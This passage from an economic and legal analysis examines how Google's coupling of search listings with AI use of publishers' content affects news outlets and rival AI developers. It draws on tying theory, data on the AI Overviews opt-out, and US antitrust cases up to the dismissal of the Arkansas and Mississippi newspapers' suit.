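A publisher may want AI Overviews to disappear and still have good reason to remain in them. Suppose only two newspapers, the *Courier* and the *Herald*, cover a flood barrier, and each would get 100 clicks a day from Google if no overview appeared.

If both newspapers let Google use their articles, an overview appears. Each newspaper loses 40 of its 100 ordinary clicks, as in the experiments, and gets 5 back through the links in the overview, leaving it with 65. The links thus supply 5 of the 65 clicks, roughly the same share as Agarwal and Sen found (about 8%).

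If only the *Courier* stays, Google can still write an overview from the *Courier*'s reporting. Suppose this overview is less detailed and has a single link, so more readers go on to the *Courier*, which gets 110 clicks. The *Herald*, listed below the overview, gets 50. If both refuse, Google has nothing to summarise, and each keeps its 100 clicks.

| | *Herald* stays | *Herald* refuses |
|---|---|---|
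| ***Courier* stays** | *Courier* 65, *Herald* 65 | *Courier* 110, *Herald* 50 |
| ***Courier* refuses** | *Courier* 50, *Herald* 110 | *Courier* 100, *Herald* 100 |

If the *Herald* stays, the *Courier* gets 65 clicks by staying and 50 by refusing. If the *Herald* refuses, the *Courier* gets 110 by staying and 100 by refusing. The *Courier* does better by staying whatever the *Herald* does, and the *Herald* can make the same calculation. Both stay and get 65 clicks each, though each would get 100 if both refused.

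This result depends on the generous assumption that a newspaper gets 110 if it stays while the other refuses. If it got only 90, the *Courier* would prefer to refuse whenever it was sure the *Herald* would too. Two editors who trusted each other could then both refuse.

With hundreds of newspapers, the trap holds even without the generous figure. Google can write the overview without the *Courier*, so the *Courier* loses its 40 ordinary clicks either way, and if it refuses, it also loses the 5 from the links. Search Engine Land likewise says the Search Console setting changes only which brands can appear in an answer that users will see anyway. To work, a joint refusal would have to include nearly every site that carries the same facts, even those that rewrite other people's stories.

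A publisher with material that nobody else has can refuse more easily. If Google cannot replace that material, its answers get worse without it, so Google has a reason to offer something to get it back.

### Who has used the opt-out

Google opened the setting to all sites on 31 August, according to the updated Google announcement that Liu cites. Only a site's owner can see whether the setting is on, so Liu looked for its effects. A site that has opted out should keep its place in the ordinary results but disappear from the sources that AI Overviews cite.

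One site, the search-marketing firm Zyppy, is known to have excluded itself, from 1 to 29 September. Its appearances in Google's AI features fell by more than 99% within an hour. In the results pages that Liu examined, AI overviews cited Zyppy on six of ten pages shortly before the exclusion and on none of seven during it.

Liu focused on about 22,000 sites that already blocked AI crawlers, reasoning that they were the most likely to leave. One dataset recorded the latest citations of 14,871 such sites, and more than 99.5% of them still appeared in overviews a week after the setting opened. Liu also compared results pages for 129,000 search terms before and after 31 August, up to 19 November, and found no rise in the share of sites that ranked well but were not cited.

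A finer test tracked each site on the same search term over time and compared blockers with sites that blocked nothing. If many blockers had left, their citation rate, previously about 43%, would have fallen. It rose by 1.1 percentage points relative to the other sites. Blockers had already been gaining slightly before August, and once Liu allowed for that trend, the change was indistinguishable from zero. When every result counted equally, the blockers' rate fell by 2.6 points, but Amazon, PubMed Central and Reddit accounted for the fall, and overviews were still citing all three in November.

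Liu could follow 423 large blockers individually, and only Reuters had disappeared from AI Overviews. In September, Overviews cited Reuters on half of the results pages where it ranked. Between 2 and 19 November it ranked on 108 pages and Overviews cited it on none, although its ordinary snippets remained. Reuters has not said whether it used the setting, but the head of its digital business told Digiday in June that the company would probably test it. Penske Media and Chegg, which had sued Google over AI Overviews, still appeared in them.

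This is strong evidence that few whole sites left in the first eleven weeks. However, Liu could not see every partial withdrawal, such as a newspaper excluding only its recipes, and the results pages came from American searches. Liu concludes that the old search penalty was not what kept most sites in AI Overviews. That fairly describes each site's own choice, but publishers may still be unhappy with the arrangement, because in a game like the one above nobody leaves even when the penalty is gone. Liu also accepts that the penalty could have deprived publishers of payment without making any of them want to leave, since a site that cannot credibly threaten to withhold its pages has little bargaining power.

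Publishers had predicted the low take-up. Stuart Forrest, formerly of the magazine publisher Bauer Media, told Digiday that Google would probably present it as proof that publishers were happy. He objected that Google includes sites by default, when an opt-in would have forced the company to persuade them to take part.

### Deciding without the numbers

Publishers also lacked the information they needed to decide whether to opt out. The reports that Google introduced in June showed a site how often its pages appeared in AI features but not how many people clicked (Google, 2026, *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console*). In the autumn Chris Dicker, whose company owns the review site *Trusted Reviews*, said that "everyone is holding off" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*). He expected the click figures to arrive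 close to Black Friday, when few publishers would risk an experiment. *The Economist* had not tested the opt-out either.

Dicker and others also wanted a separate choice for each feature. A publisher that would leave AI Overviews but values its links in AI Mode has to accept or refuse both. In Discover, the setting covers only the AI features, but Dicker told Digiday in June that Google might eventually bundle all of Discover into the same choice. He said many publishers rely on Discover too heavily to opt out.

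Google began giving sites worldwide data on their clicks from AI features on 1 December, two days before the CMA's deadline for the UK. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, examined the figures for several sites the same day. In Search, the AI features supplied a noticeable minority of a typical site's clicks, usually with a lower click-through rate than Search as a whole. In Discover, they accounted for a large share of most publishers' visibility but a much smaller share of their clicks. Wilson-Beales cautions that these sites are not a fair sample of the web.

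The new figures show a publisher how many clicks it would put at risk by leaving, but it would probably lose fewer, because some readers would find the site through its ordinary listing instead. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes what appears to be Zyppy's trial, which also suggested a possible lift in clicks on the site's regular results. One marketing firm's experience is a poor guide for a newspaper, which could learn more by using the setting to exclude one section for a month and comparing it with the rest.

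### Payment for staying in

Google has also begun to pay some publishers. According to trade reports from September 2026, which Liu cites, about a hundred publishers take part, all by invitation, and Google pays them when their content contributes to an AI answer. Their names are not public. Agarwal and Sen expect such deals to favour large publishers, because small ones have little bargaining power. They also doubt that a licence fee can replace what a visit brings beyond advertising, such as the chance to win a subscriber.

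*'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026) cites a June *New York Post* report that Google had threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot AI deals if they opted out of AI Overviews. If the report is correct, a publisher that opts out no longer risks its search listing but may give up income that its competitors receive.

Such a condition could be ordinary, since a buyer that pays to use articles in AI answers has no reason to pay a newspaper that withholds them. It would be harder to defend if the deals also covered other products, because Google would be using payment for one service to obtain consent for another. Outsiders cannot tell what the deals cover without seeing the contracts.

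## When does bundling help a dominant firm win a second market?

Coupling search with AI may cost publishers money even if rival AI developers lose nothing. Economists use the theory of tying to work out whether rivals are harmed too. A firm ties when it supplies one product (the tying product) only on condition that the customer also takes another (the tied product). Bundling is a broader term for selling products together, whether or not customers can also buy them separately. Nearly all of this theory concerns sellers, but Google gives search listings away and takes content in return, so only some of the results apply.

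### Bundling to charge customers more

A firm can profit from bundling even if it has no rival to exclude. Film distributors once licensed films to cinemas in blocks, and the US Supreme Court twice ruled against them, holding that they forced cinemas to buy films they did not want. In 1963 the economist George Stigler suggested that the distributors were only trying to get a higher total price.

Suppose one cinema would pay 90 for a western and 40 for a musical, while another would pay 60 for the western and 70 for the musical. A distributor that sells the films separately earns the most by charging 60 for the western and 40 for the musical, and collects 200 in total. But each cinema would pay 130 for the pair, so a distributor that sells only the pair collects 260.

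The bundle earns more because the cinema that values the western more values the musical less, so the two cinemas would pay similar amounts for the pair. Adams and Yellen (1976), in *Commodity Bundling and the Burden of Monopoly*, developed the idea with a graph that plots each customer by what they would pay for each of two goods. Schmalensee (1981), in *Commodity Bundling*, assumed these valuations are normally distributed and found that selling only the bundle apparently always leaves customers worse off than selling the goods separately. According to *Bundling Information Goods*, charging one price for a bundle may also be the best strategy for goods that cost nothing to copy, such as web pages.

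Bundling raises profit in this way only if the seller has some control over its prices and customers value the goods differently. No competitor is needed, and the extra profit comes from the customers.

Google's coupling may work partly in this way. A search engine that lists sites for free leaves them the whole value of their listings. If it requires AI rights in return for listing, it collects something from every site, and more from a newspaper with 50,000 articles than from a plumber with five pages. The newspaper probably also gets more visitors from search, so what a site gives up rises roughly with how much it benefits. The match is loose, since a small recipe site may get a lot of traffic from very few pages.

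### The argument that there is only one monopoly profit

American courts long feared that a firm could use a monopoly in one market to gain a monopoly in another. From the 1950s, economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago attacked this "leverage theory". Robert Bork wrote in 1978 that perhaps no other theory of its kind had been so "thoroughly and repeatedly demolished".

*Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (Whinston 1989, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1990) reproduces an example by Richard Posner. A customer will pay up to $1 for a unit of computation, which takes one second of machine time and ten punch cards. Anyone can buy cards for 1 cent each. The computer monopolist can charge 90 cents for the machine time and let the customer spend 10 cents on cards elsewhere. If it instead requires the customer to buy cards from it at 10 cents each, the cards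 take up the whole dollar and it must provide the machine time for free. The customer cares only about the total price, so the monopolist gains nothing by taking over the card business.

The argument depends on three conditions. The monopolist must be free to set the price of the first product, so that it already earns all the profit its monopoly allows. The market for the second product must be competitive, with no advantage for large producers. All sales must happen at once, so that the monopolist gives up no later profits.

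To apply the argument to content, suppose that appearing in search is worth 100 a year to a publisher, and that letting a developer use its pages for AI costs the publisher 8, mostly in lost visits. If the search firm charged for listings, it could ask 100 and pay the publisher 8 for AI use, leaving it with 92. If it bundled the two, the publisher would pay at most 92 for the listing, because AI use would still cost it 8, so the search firm would again have 92 and gain nothing from bundling.

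But Google does not charge for ordinary listings, so the publisher keeps the whole 100. Google can take 8 of it by also demanding AI use, and the publisher still gains 92 by staying. The Chicago argument therefore fails at its first condition. Google does collect some money from sites indirectly. Singh and Scott Morton point out that it has let advertisers bid on competitors' brand names since 2004, so a newspaper may have to buy adverts to come first in a search for its own name. These adverts are unlikely to cost the newspaper the full value of being found.

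This explains why the coupling could be profitable for Google, but in the example all the profit comes from publishers. Economists who responded to the Chicago school studied how a tie can also hurt competitors.

### Whinston's reply

Whinston dropped the assumption of a competitive second market. In his model, making the second product has fixed costs, which a producer must pay however little it sells, so a rival that loses enough sales will leave. He also assumed that the monopolist can commit to selling only the bundle, for example by designing the two products as one.

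Suppose every customer would pay 100 for the monopolist's first product, which costs nothing to make, and 20 for a second product. The monopolist can make the second product for 8. A rival can make it for 6, but also has fixed costs of 1 per customer.

If the monopolist sells the products separately, the rival charges just under 8 and wins the second market. The rival makes a profit of almost 1 per customer after its fixed costs, and the monopolist earns 100 from its first product.

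If the monopolist sells only the bundle, a customer who buys from the rival must do without the first product. Even if the rival sells at its cost of 6, the customer gains only 14. The monopolist can match that by charging 106 for a bundle worth 120, and it keeps 98 after paying 8 to make the second product. The rival sells nothing and cannot cover its fixed costs. Once the rival has left, the monopolist can charge 120 and keep 112.

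Bundling therefore earns the monopolist 98 while the rival stays in the market and 112 after it leaves, compared with 100 from separate sales, so it is more profitable than separate sales only if the rival leaves. Commitment matters in this version of the model because a monopolist that could easily return to separate sales would do so as long as the rival stayed, and the rival would know this.

If the second product comes from a competitive industry without scale advantages, bundling is never worthwhile, as the Chicago school said. If many customers do not want the first product, a rival can survive by selling to them. Whinston also found that a monopolist has no reason to exclude rivals when customers cannot use the second product without the first, because a rival's better version of the second lets the monopolist charge more for the first. This does not hold if a cheaper, inferior substitute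 for the first product limits its price, or if the second product has other uses, for example as replacement parts.

Whinston's model fits AI in part. A developer has to spend heavily on training before it earns anything, and a chatbot can use a newspaper's articles whether or not Google lists them. But in the model each customer buys the second product from only one firm, so the rival loses every sale the monopolist wins.

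### Protecting the first market

A monopolist may also tie to protect the monopoly it already has. Carlton and Waldman (2002), in *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power*, considered a rival that makes a better complementary product, one that people use with the monopolist's. The rival might later enter the monopolist's own market, because it would then keep more of the value of its better product. If the monopolist ties now, the rival cannot sell its complement, which makes later entry less worthwhile.

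This works only if there is a cost of entering the market for the complement or there are network effects, which make a product more useful as more people adopt it. Otherwise, the rival could wait and enter both markets later. Microsoft was the motivating example. A successful independent web browser might have grown into a substitute for Windows, and Microsoft built its own browser into Windows.

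*Tying, Upgrades, and Switching Costs in Durable-Goods Markets* (Carlton and Waldman, 2005) deals with products that customers keep for years and upgrade. A monopolist cannot always collect the profit from next year's upgrade in this year's price, so it may tie its products to be the firm that sells the upgrade. This works only if customers cannot undo the tie. If they can add the rival's product to the bundle, the monopolist only gives its own version away.

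An AI assistant resembles the browser in this story. People may first use one alongside a search engine and later instead of one. If assistants need current web pages to give good answers, a search firm would protect its main business by making those pages expensive or hard for them to get. That gives Google a plausible motive, but it is not evidence that the strategy works. OpenAI and Anthropic already run their own search crawlers, so the tie did not stop them from entering. It is more likely to discourage a smaller company that has yet to start. The tie is also easy to undo, because a user can open a rival assistant in another browser tab.

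### When the price cannot fall below zero

Search engines and many chatbots are free to use and make money from advertising or other sources. Choi and Jeon (2021), in *A Leverage Theory of Tying in Two-Sided Markets with Nonnegative Price Constraints*, showed that tying can be profitable in such markets even when the monopolist cannot commit to it.

Suppose again that a monopolist's product is worth 100 to each customer. In a second market, a rival's product is worth 3 more to each customer than the monopolist's, and each user brings in 10 of advertising revenue. Production costs nothing. Both firms would pay people to use their product because of the advertising revenue, but neither can, because people would take the money without really using the product. Choi and Jeon give the example of paying for Google searches, which would lead people to write software that searched all day.

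Without a tie, the monopolist's best option is to offer its second product for free. The rival charges 3 for its better product and earns 13 per customer. If the monopolist ties its products and charges 97 for the bundle, customers who can have only the bundle or the rival's product will choose the bundle, even if the rival cuts its price to zero. The monopolist then collects 107, including 10 from advertisers.

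The result depends on the rival being unable to charge a price below zero. If it could pay customers 10 each, the monopolist would have to cut the price of its bundle to 87 and would earn 97 in all, less than the 100 it could make without tying. The price floor therefore creates a profit for the monopolist to capture and limits the rival's response.

This reasoning holds only if the advertising revenue exceeds the rival's advantage in quality, the same people want both products, and the rival has no good bundle of its own. Choi and Jeon also found that when customers can use both second products at some inconvenience, tying becomes less profitable as more of them do so. With the numbers above, tying is profitable only if more than 30% of customers use only the monopolist's version, and it is never profitable if everyone uses both.

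The theory applies most naturally to people who search. Google puts its AI answer at the top of a page they have already opened, and competitors can't undercut it because it is free. *Groundhog Day for Publishers*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that the real competition problem lies here. Standalone assistants have no comparable way to reach users, so Google's placement of its own answers could keep them small. This harm would occur even if Google paid every publisher in full.

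The price floor is less relevant to Google's dealings with publishers. Choi and Jeon note that it matters less when the customers are firms, because firms are easier to monitor. Google can count how often it uses a newspaper's article and pay accordingly, as it has begun to do with some publishers. The opportunity with publishers arises because Google has chosen not to charge for listings, whereas Choi and Jeon's theory depends on a price that firms cannot lower.

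### Publishers can supply everyone

An article is what economists call a non-rival good. OpenAI can copy it an hour after Google has, and both have the whole text, whereas leather that goes into one company's shoes cannot go into another's.

A publisher that admits Googlebot can still admit every other crawler or sell licences to every developer that asks. In Choi and Jeon's terms, all the publishers are free to "use both", the extreme case in which a tie no longer takes anything from the rival. The central step in Whinston's model is also missing, because a rival does not lose a sale when Google gains access to an article. A publisher could sell a developer exclusive rights, but the coupling does not require exclusivity.

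If the coupling shuts rivals out, it must do so in other ways. Rivals may have to pay for content that the search firm gets free, or do without some of it. Whether the coupling excludes anyone depends on how much they pay and how much content they go without.

### Who pays when search and AI are coupled?

In the example, the publisher gains 100 a year from its search listing and loses 8 from each developer that uses its pages for AI. If developers ask separately, it wants at least 8 from each, including the search firm. If the search firm instead makes AI use a condition of being listed, it pays nothing, and the publisher accepts because refusing would cost it 100. A rival has no listing to withhold, so it still has to pay 8. Across 10,000 such publishers, the rival pays 80,000 and the search firm pays nothing.

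The coupling changes the search firm's bill, but the rival would have to pay 80,000 with or without it, so the gap of 80,000 is weaker evidence of a barrier to entry than it appears. Jean Tirole's primer *The Analysis of Tying Cases* recommends asking first whether a tie is likely to make rivals leave the market or stay out of it, as economists do with predatory pricing. In a reply to Tirole, Carlton and Waldman agreed that the main danger to welfare arises when tying drives rivals out of the market or raises their costs.

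The table applies this test to a rival that expects to earn 90,000 a year from its AI product before paying publishers. In the last column, the search firm uses its advantage to improve its own product, and the rival's expected earnings fall to 70,000.

| Yearly amounts | Separate consent | Coupled, search firm keeps the saving | Coupled, search firm competes harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search firm pays publishers | 80,000 | 0 | 0 |
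| Rival's earnings before paying publishers | 90,000 | 90,000 | 70,000 |
| Rival pays publishers, if it enters | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Rival's profit, if it enters | 10,000 | 10,000 | −10,000 |
| Does the rival enter? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publishers' fees minus their AI costs | 0 | −80,000 | −80,000 |

In the middle column, the coupling only moves 80,000 from publishers to the search firm. Publishers may have a serious grievance, but the rival's position does not change. In the last column, the rival stays out. Publishers lose the same amount in both cases, so their losses cannot show whether competition has suffered.

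The two coupled cases differ in whether free content gives the search firm a reason to compete harder. If publishers would otherwise charge a flat annual fee for training, the firm saves the same amount however many users it attracts, so the saving gives it no new reason to improve its product. A company short of cash might need the savings to pay for improvements, but Google is not short of cash.

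If publishers would charge for each use, the saving does affect competition. Singh and Scott Morton point out that publishers can meter and price grounding, because developers keep returning for it. Suppose an AI answer brings in 5 cents of advertising and takes 2 cents of computing. If the search firm and its rival each pay publishers 2 cents an answer, each makes a profit of 1 cent. If the coupling spares the search firm that payment, its profit is 3 cents, so each extra user is worth more to it. It can show fewer adverts, bring in 3.5 cents an answer and still make a profit of 1.5 cents. A rival that cut its advertising to the same level would lose half a cent on every answer.

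On this reasoning, free grounding is more likely than free training to exclude rivals. The advantage still has to be large relative to the other differences between the two firms. If computing cost 20 cents an answer and publishers charged a tenth of a cent, the fee would not drive any firm out of the market.

### Would rivals really pay 8?

Most websites do not demand payment from AI developers, although the example assumes that every publisher demands it from the rival. In Liu's count, 89% of sites blocked no AI crawler, so other developers could also copy their pages without paying. If that share held among the 10,000 publishers, at most 1,100 would demand payment from the rival, and the gap would shrink from 80,000 to 8,800. The sites that block crawlers are more often news publishers, whose pages may be more valuable than average for answering questions about current events.

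Singh and Scott Morton go further and argue that a dominant buyer's cheap supply can raise its rivals' costs. They give the example of the small search engines DuckDuckGo, Ecosia and Qwant, which lack the bargaining power to get publishers' data on terms like Google's. These companies do have worse terms than Google, but the coupling raises their costs only if publishers ask them for more than they would have without it.

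Publishers might do that if they had lost income to Google and tried to make it up by charging weaker buyers more. The opposite is also possible. Once an AI Overview has answered a reader's question, a second AI answer elsewhere takes away fewer visits, so letting a rival use the article may cost the publisher 5 instead of 8. A developer may also offer less for material that its largest competitor already gets for free. That would reduce the publisher's licensing income but make the rival's content cheaper. Theory alone does not show which effect is stronger.

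### Pages a rival cannot get

Some publishers would refuse AI use at any price a developer would offer. Suppose each publisher's pages are worth 10 a year to a developer. For 7,000 of the 10,000 publishers, AI use costs 8, so a rival can strike a deal with them. For the other 3,000, which might be specialist news sites whose readers come for a single fact, AI use costs 20. The rival will not pay more than 10, so it goes without their pages. The search firm gets all 10,000, because even the specialist sites would rather lose 20 than the 100 that search brings them.

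In this case, bundling gives the search firm material that no competitor can profitably buy. It also wastes money overall, because the specialist sites lose 60,000 a year while the search firm gains only 30,000. The two sides would not agree to this use of the content if they could bargain freely.

Whether the missing 30% matters depends on what is in it. A rival can find a football score or the capital of Peru on thousands of other sites, but it may have no other source for a report from a local court. A developer that lacks that report for grounding will answer some questions badly. Lacking it for training matters less, because one more account of ordinary court procedure adds little to what the model has already learned from others. The later discussion of frontier developers takes up the evidence on how large these gaps are in practice.

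A rival could also lose coverage because publishers close. Singh and Scott Morton warn that falling income will drive some out of business and leave less original material for everyone, including the developers of future models. This would harm readers, but Google would lose those pages too, so it would not obviously gain an advantage over its competitors.

ICLE's paper describes three situations in which AI summaries could take traffic from publishers without creating a competition problem: Google has agreements with only some publishers, a new company without market power offers the summaries, or Google offers them as a separate service outside Search. These cases show that lost traffic is not enough to prove harm to competition, but they do not resolve the complaint about consent. If Google offered AI answers on a separate site but still required all publishers in its search index to supply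 content for them, publishers would face the same choice as before.

### Reasons to keep search and AI together

Some benefits of joining search and AI don't come from excluding anyone. A shared crawler puts less load on sites' servers and saves Google from building and running a second system to copy the web. With separate crawlers, a developer would also sometimes have two versions of the same article, copied at different times.

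This is a good argument for a shared crawler but not for a single consent, because control tokens already let one copy carry several permissions. Separate consent adds the cost of recording those permissions and respecting them inside the company. That cost may not be trivial, but separate consent does not double the number of crawler visits.

Integration may also produce a better product. A person who asks about a flood barrier can read a summary, check its sources and see ordinary results on the same page. The ranking system helps the model find reliable pages, and the summary can point to pages the person would not otherwise have found. If many publishers withdrew, answers could become less complete or rely on worse sources. But in Agarwal and Sen's two-week experiment, AI Overviews did not make people more satisfied with their searches, though the answers may have improved since.

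Negotiating separately with 10,000 publishers would cost money too. If each negotiation cost 3, a developer would spend 30,000 before paying any publisher, and many small sites would not be worth the trouble. Including every site by default avoids these negotiations. This does not require the coupling, because a site can be included automatically and still be allowed to leave without losing its search listing.

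Another argument for requiring both permissions together is that it would stop publishers from benefiting from AI answers without supplying training data. A newspaper might welcome the visits that links in AI answers bring but refuse to let its articles train the model that writes the answers. One newspaper's articles make almost no difference to the model's quality, so each publisher can refuse and lose nothing. If thousands refuse, the model may get worse and all of them may receive fewer visits.

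The strength of this argument depends on whether training on the refused pages would improve the model's answers. A model trained on other material can often summarise a new article well, and grounding relies on this ability. Even where training on the refused pages would help, a developer could require publishers to allow it in return for links in its AI answers. A publisher that refused would lose those links but keep its ordinary search listing. The argument therefore supports Google tying consent for training to consent for grounding, but not making either a condition of appearing in search.

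## Is the coupling unlawful tying under US antitrust law?

By December 2026, no American court had held that Google broke the law by coupling search visibility with AI use. Judge Mehta, who ruled in 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained its search monopoly, dismissed three publishers' suits about the coupling in 2026, before the parties had exchanged evidence. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they describe a plausible violation, so Mehta's rulings concern the publishers' legal theories more than Google's conduct.

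Most of those theories were versions of tying. Tying law, like the economic theory, developed around sellers that make a customer buy a second product, so it fits publishers poorly.

### The test for a tie

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Section 2 prohibits monopolisation. A tie can violate either section.

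In *Northern Pacific Railway v. United States* (1958), the Supreme Court gave the standard definition of a tie, which is an agreement to sell one product only if the buyer also takes a different one, or at least promises not to buy that product elsewhere. Congress had granted the railway millions of acres along its route. When the railway sold or leased this land, it usually required the new occupant to use its trains to ship whatever the land produced, as long as its rates matched its competitors'. The Court held that this was unlawful.

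In *Jefferson Parish Hospital v. Hyde* (1984), the Supreme Court explained when two things count as separate products. A Louisiana hospital required surgical patients to use anaesthetists from a single firm, and an anaesthetist it had turned away sued. Nobody has major surgery without anaesthesia, but the Court still found two products, because patients and surgeons often asked for a particular anaesthetist. It looked at the demand for each service, not at how closely the two worked together. The hospital still won because about 70% of the parish's patients went to other hospitals, which left it with too little market power to force its anaesthetists on patients.

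In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), Kodak sold copier parts only to customers who used its own repair service or repaired their machines themselves. Independent repair firms sued, and the Supreme Court allowed the case to go to trial, reasoning that parts and repairs could be separate products if enough customers wanted them separately for separate supply to be efficient.

Under these cases, a plaintiff must show that there are two separate products, that the seller has market power over the first, that the seller leaves customers no choice but to take the second product from it, and that the tie affects a substantial amount of trade in that second product. If the plaintiff proves all four, the traditional rule treats the tie as illegal *per se*, meaning the court does not weigh its benefits. Four of the nine justices in *Jefferson Parish* wanted to abandon that rule.

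Even a conventional tying claim, brought by customers who paid for both products, can fail at the pleading stage. Some businesses alleged that Google forced them to buy its data on places when they bought its maps for their websites. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Defeats Appeal of GPS Navigation Market Antitrust Lawsuit* (2025), a federal appeals court agreed that they had not plausibly alleged a violation.

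### Why software often gets a different rule

In 2001 the government argued that Microsoft had tied its web browser to Windows. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions bind Judge Mehta, refused to apply the per se rule to software platforms such as Windows because it did not want to penalise useful new combinations. When a company first combines two products, customers have been buying them separately, so a test based on past demand would count the combination as a tie even if customers soon came to prefer it.

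The court sent the tying claim back to be decided under the "rule of reason", which requires the plaintiff to prove actual harm to competition and lets the defendant justify its conduct. The government then dropped it. But the same court upheld much of the monopolisation case, finding that Microsoft had unlawfully protected its monopoly partly by making its browser difficult to remove, even though that conduct might not have been an illegal tie.

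The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, followed this approach in *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023). Apple required developers who sold digital goods in iPhone apps to use its payment system. The judges agreed that app distribution and payment processing were separate products, but they applied the rule of reason, and Apple won because Epic had not proved that Apple could achieve the same benefits in a less restrictive way.

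Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal court in Virginia took the stricter approach to Google's advertising business in April 2025. Publishers use an ad server to manage the advertising space on their pages and an ad exchange to auction it. Google supplied real-time bids from its exchange only to publishers that also used its ad server, and Brinkema found this tie illegal per se. Both products were software, but publishers already treated them as separate services and could get ad servers from other companies. In September 2026 she refused to make Google sell parts of the business but accepted most of the proposed limits on its conduct, according to *Google Divestiture Rejected, Most Behavioral Remedies Accepted In Antitrust Suit* (Mealey's, 2026).

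The advertising case shows that courts can still condemn a software tie outright, but it is an imperfect precedent for publishers objecting to the use of their content for AI. Publishers in that case were Google's customers for both services, whereas here they receive only search and give up their content for AI use.

It is unclear whether a court would apply the per se rule or the rule of reason to the coupling. Google would cite the Microsoft decision to argue for the rule of reason, because it has built AI answers into an existing product. A publisher could reply that it objects to what Google requires it to permit, and that Google could let sites refuse while keeping the same results page. The choice of rule matters because the publisher would have to prove that the coupling harmed competition under the rule of reason but not under the per se rule, and the economics of non-rival content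 would make that difficult to prove.

### Singh and Scott Morton's argument

Singh and Scott Morton, a lawyer and an economist at Yale, make the most developed case for liability. Scott Morton was formerly chief economist of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. They argue that Google violates Section 2 both by tying and by abusing monopsony power, which is market power held by a buyer. In their account, search indexing is the tying service and permission to use the publisher's content for AI is the tied item. One sentence of their article swaps these labels, but the argument makes sense only as described here, because publishers need to be indexed and Google uses that need to obtain the permission.

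Plaintiffs have good evidence of separate products if a court looks at what publishers want. Many newspapers have blocked OpenAI's crawler while staying in Google Search, and some developers pay for licences. OpenAI and Anthropic also run separate crawlers, which shows that separate permissions are practical. The result is less clear if a court looks at what search users want, since they may see an AI Overview as one more kind of search result.

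The evidence that Google imposed a condition varies by AI use. Publishers can use Google-Extended to refuse training of the general Gemini models without losing search visibility, so Singh and Scott Morton's claim that they cannot refuse AI uses without losing it is too broad. The condition was clearest for AI Overviews before Google introduced the Search Console setting, and it may still apply to fine-tuning of Google's search models.

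Market power in search is the easiest element of a tying claim to establish, since Judge Mehta has already found that Google has a monopoly. That finding is not yet final, because Google and the Justice Department have both appealed parts of the case. According to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, they asked the D.C. Circuit to hear arguments as early as 9 December 2026.

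The effect on the tied market is the hardest element to prove. A conventional tie takes customers from rival sellers of the second product. Here the equivalent rivals would be other AI developers that want publishers' content, but Google's copying takes nothing from them. Singh and Scott Morton focus instead on the harm to publishers, including layoffs and closures.

If publishers are only suppliers, these losses could be no more than a bad bargain. *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI* (Singh, 2026) argues that AI Overviews turned Google from an intermediary into a competitor. On that view, publishers are also rivals whom Google is excluding. The argument has some force, but a plaintiff would have to define a market in which Google and the newspaper compete, and show that Google has, or is close to having, monopoly power there.

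A monopsony claim is another option, because it places the harm in the market where publishers supply content. The Supreme Court said in *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007) that similar standards should generally apply to monopoly and monopsony. Singh and Scott Morton describe Google's search monopoly and its power over publishers as "two sides of the same coin". This is persuasive for search indexing, where Google has no comparable rival, but less so for AI, where there are more buyers of content and some of them pay.

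American law does not prohibit a dominant buyer from bargaining hard. In *Kartell v. Blue Shield* (1984), doctors challenged a large Massachusetts insurer that paid them only if they accepted its fee as full payment. The court assumed that the insurer had substantial market power but still ruled for it, treating it as a buyer negotiating the price of what it bought. Google can make a similar argument. Its opponents could reply that it obtained part of its bargaining power unlawfully. But Judge Mehta based his 2024 ruling on contracts that made Google the default search engine on browsers and phones, so they would still need to show that the AI coupling itself helped Google keep or extend its power.

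### Why publishers also pleaded reciprocal dealing

Some cases in which the customer supplies the second item count as reciprocal dealing, where one company deals with another only if the other also deals with it. In *Betaseed v. U and I* (1982), a sugar company agreed to process farmers' sugar beets only if they bought its seed, so the farmers were both its suppliers and its customers. A competing seed company complained that it had lost their business. The Ninth Circuit treated such forced arrangements as closely related to tying.

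The publishers' version has the same two-way structure. Google provides search traffic and receives content in return, so the theory does not require treating the newspaper as the buyer of an AI product. It also seems to describe the old exchange between websites and search engines.

This theory has two weaknesses. First, it requires an agreement to exchange, and Google makes no promise to any site about how much traffic it will send. Second, the sugar company's condition took sales from the rival seed company because a farmer needs only so much seed, whereas a publisher that supplies Google can still supply everyone else.

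### The Arkansas and Mississippi newspapers

The first ruling came on 20 March 2026, when Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed *Helena World Chronicle, LLC et al. v. Google LLC et al.* Helena World Chronicle, which publishes two news sites in Arkansas, and Emmerich Newspapers, which publishes 22 from Mississippi, had sued on behalf of American news publishers whose sites Google had indexed since November 2019.

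Before addressing the tying claim, he considered whether the newspapers could sue over the search market at all. A private antitrust plaintiff must show "antitrust injury", meaning harm that the plaintiff suffers in the market where competition was reduced, and because of that reduction. Suppose a cannery unlawfully drives out its competitors in canned tomatoes. Shoppers pay more, and farmers who supplied the other canneries lose sales, but courts usually regard the farmers' harm as too indirect. If the canneries had instead agreed to pay farmers less for tomatoes, the farmers would be the direct victims and could sue.

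The newspapers described themselves as suppliers of content to Google. Judge Mehta compared them to the farmers in the first case, because they alleged that Google had weakened competition among search engines but had suffered their own losses as publishers. They also described themselves as buyers of search traffic. He replied that this would make traffic both what they bought and the payment they received for their articles. He also saw no contract, since on the facts alleged, publishers made their pages available "in the hope that Google users will navigate there".

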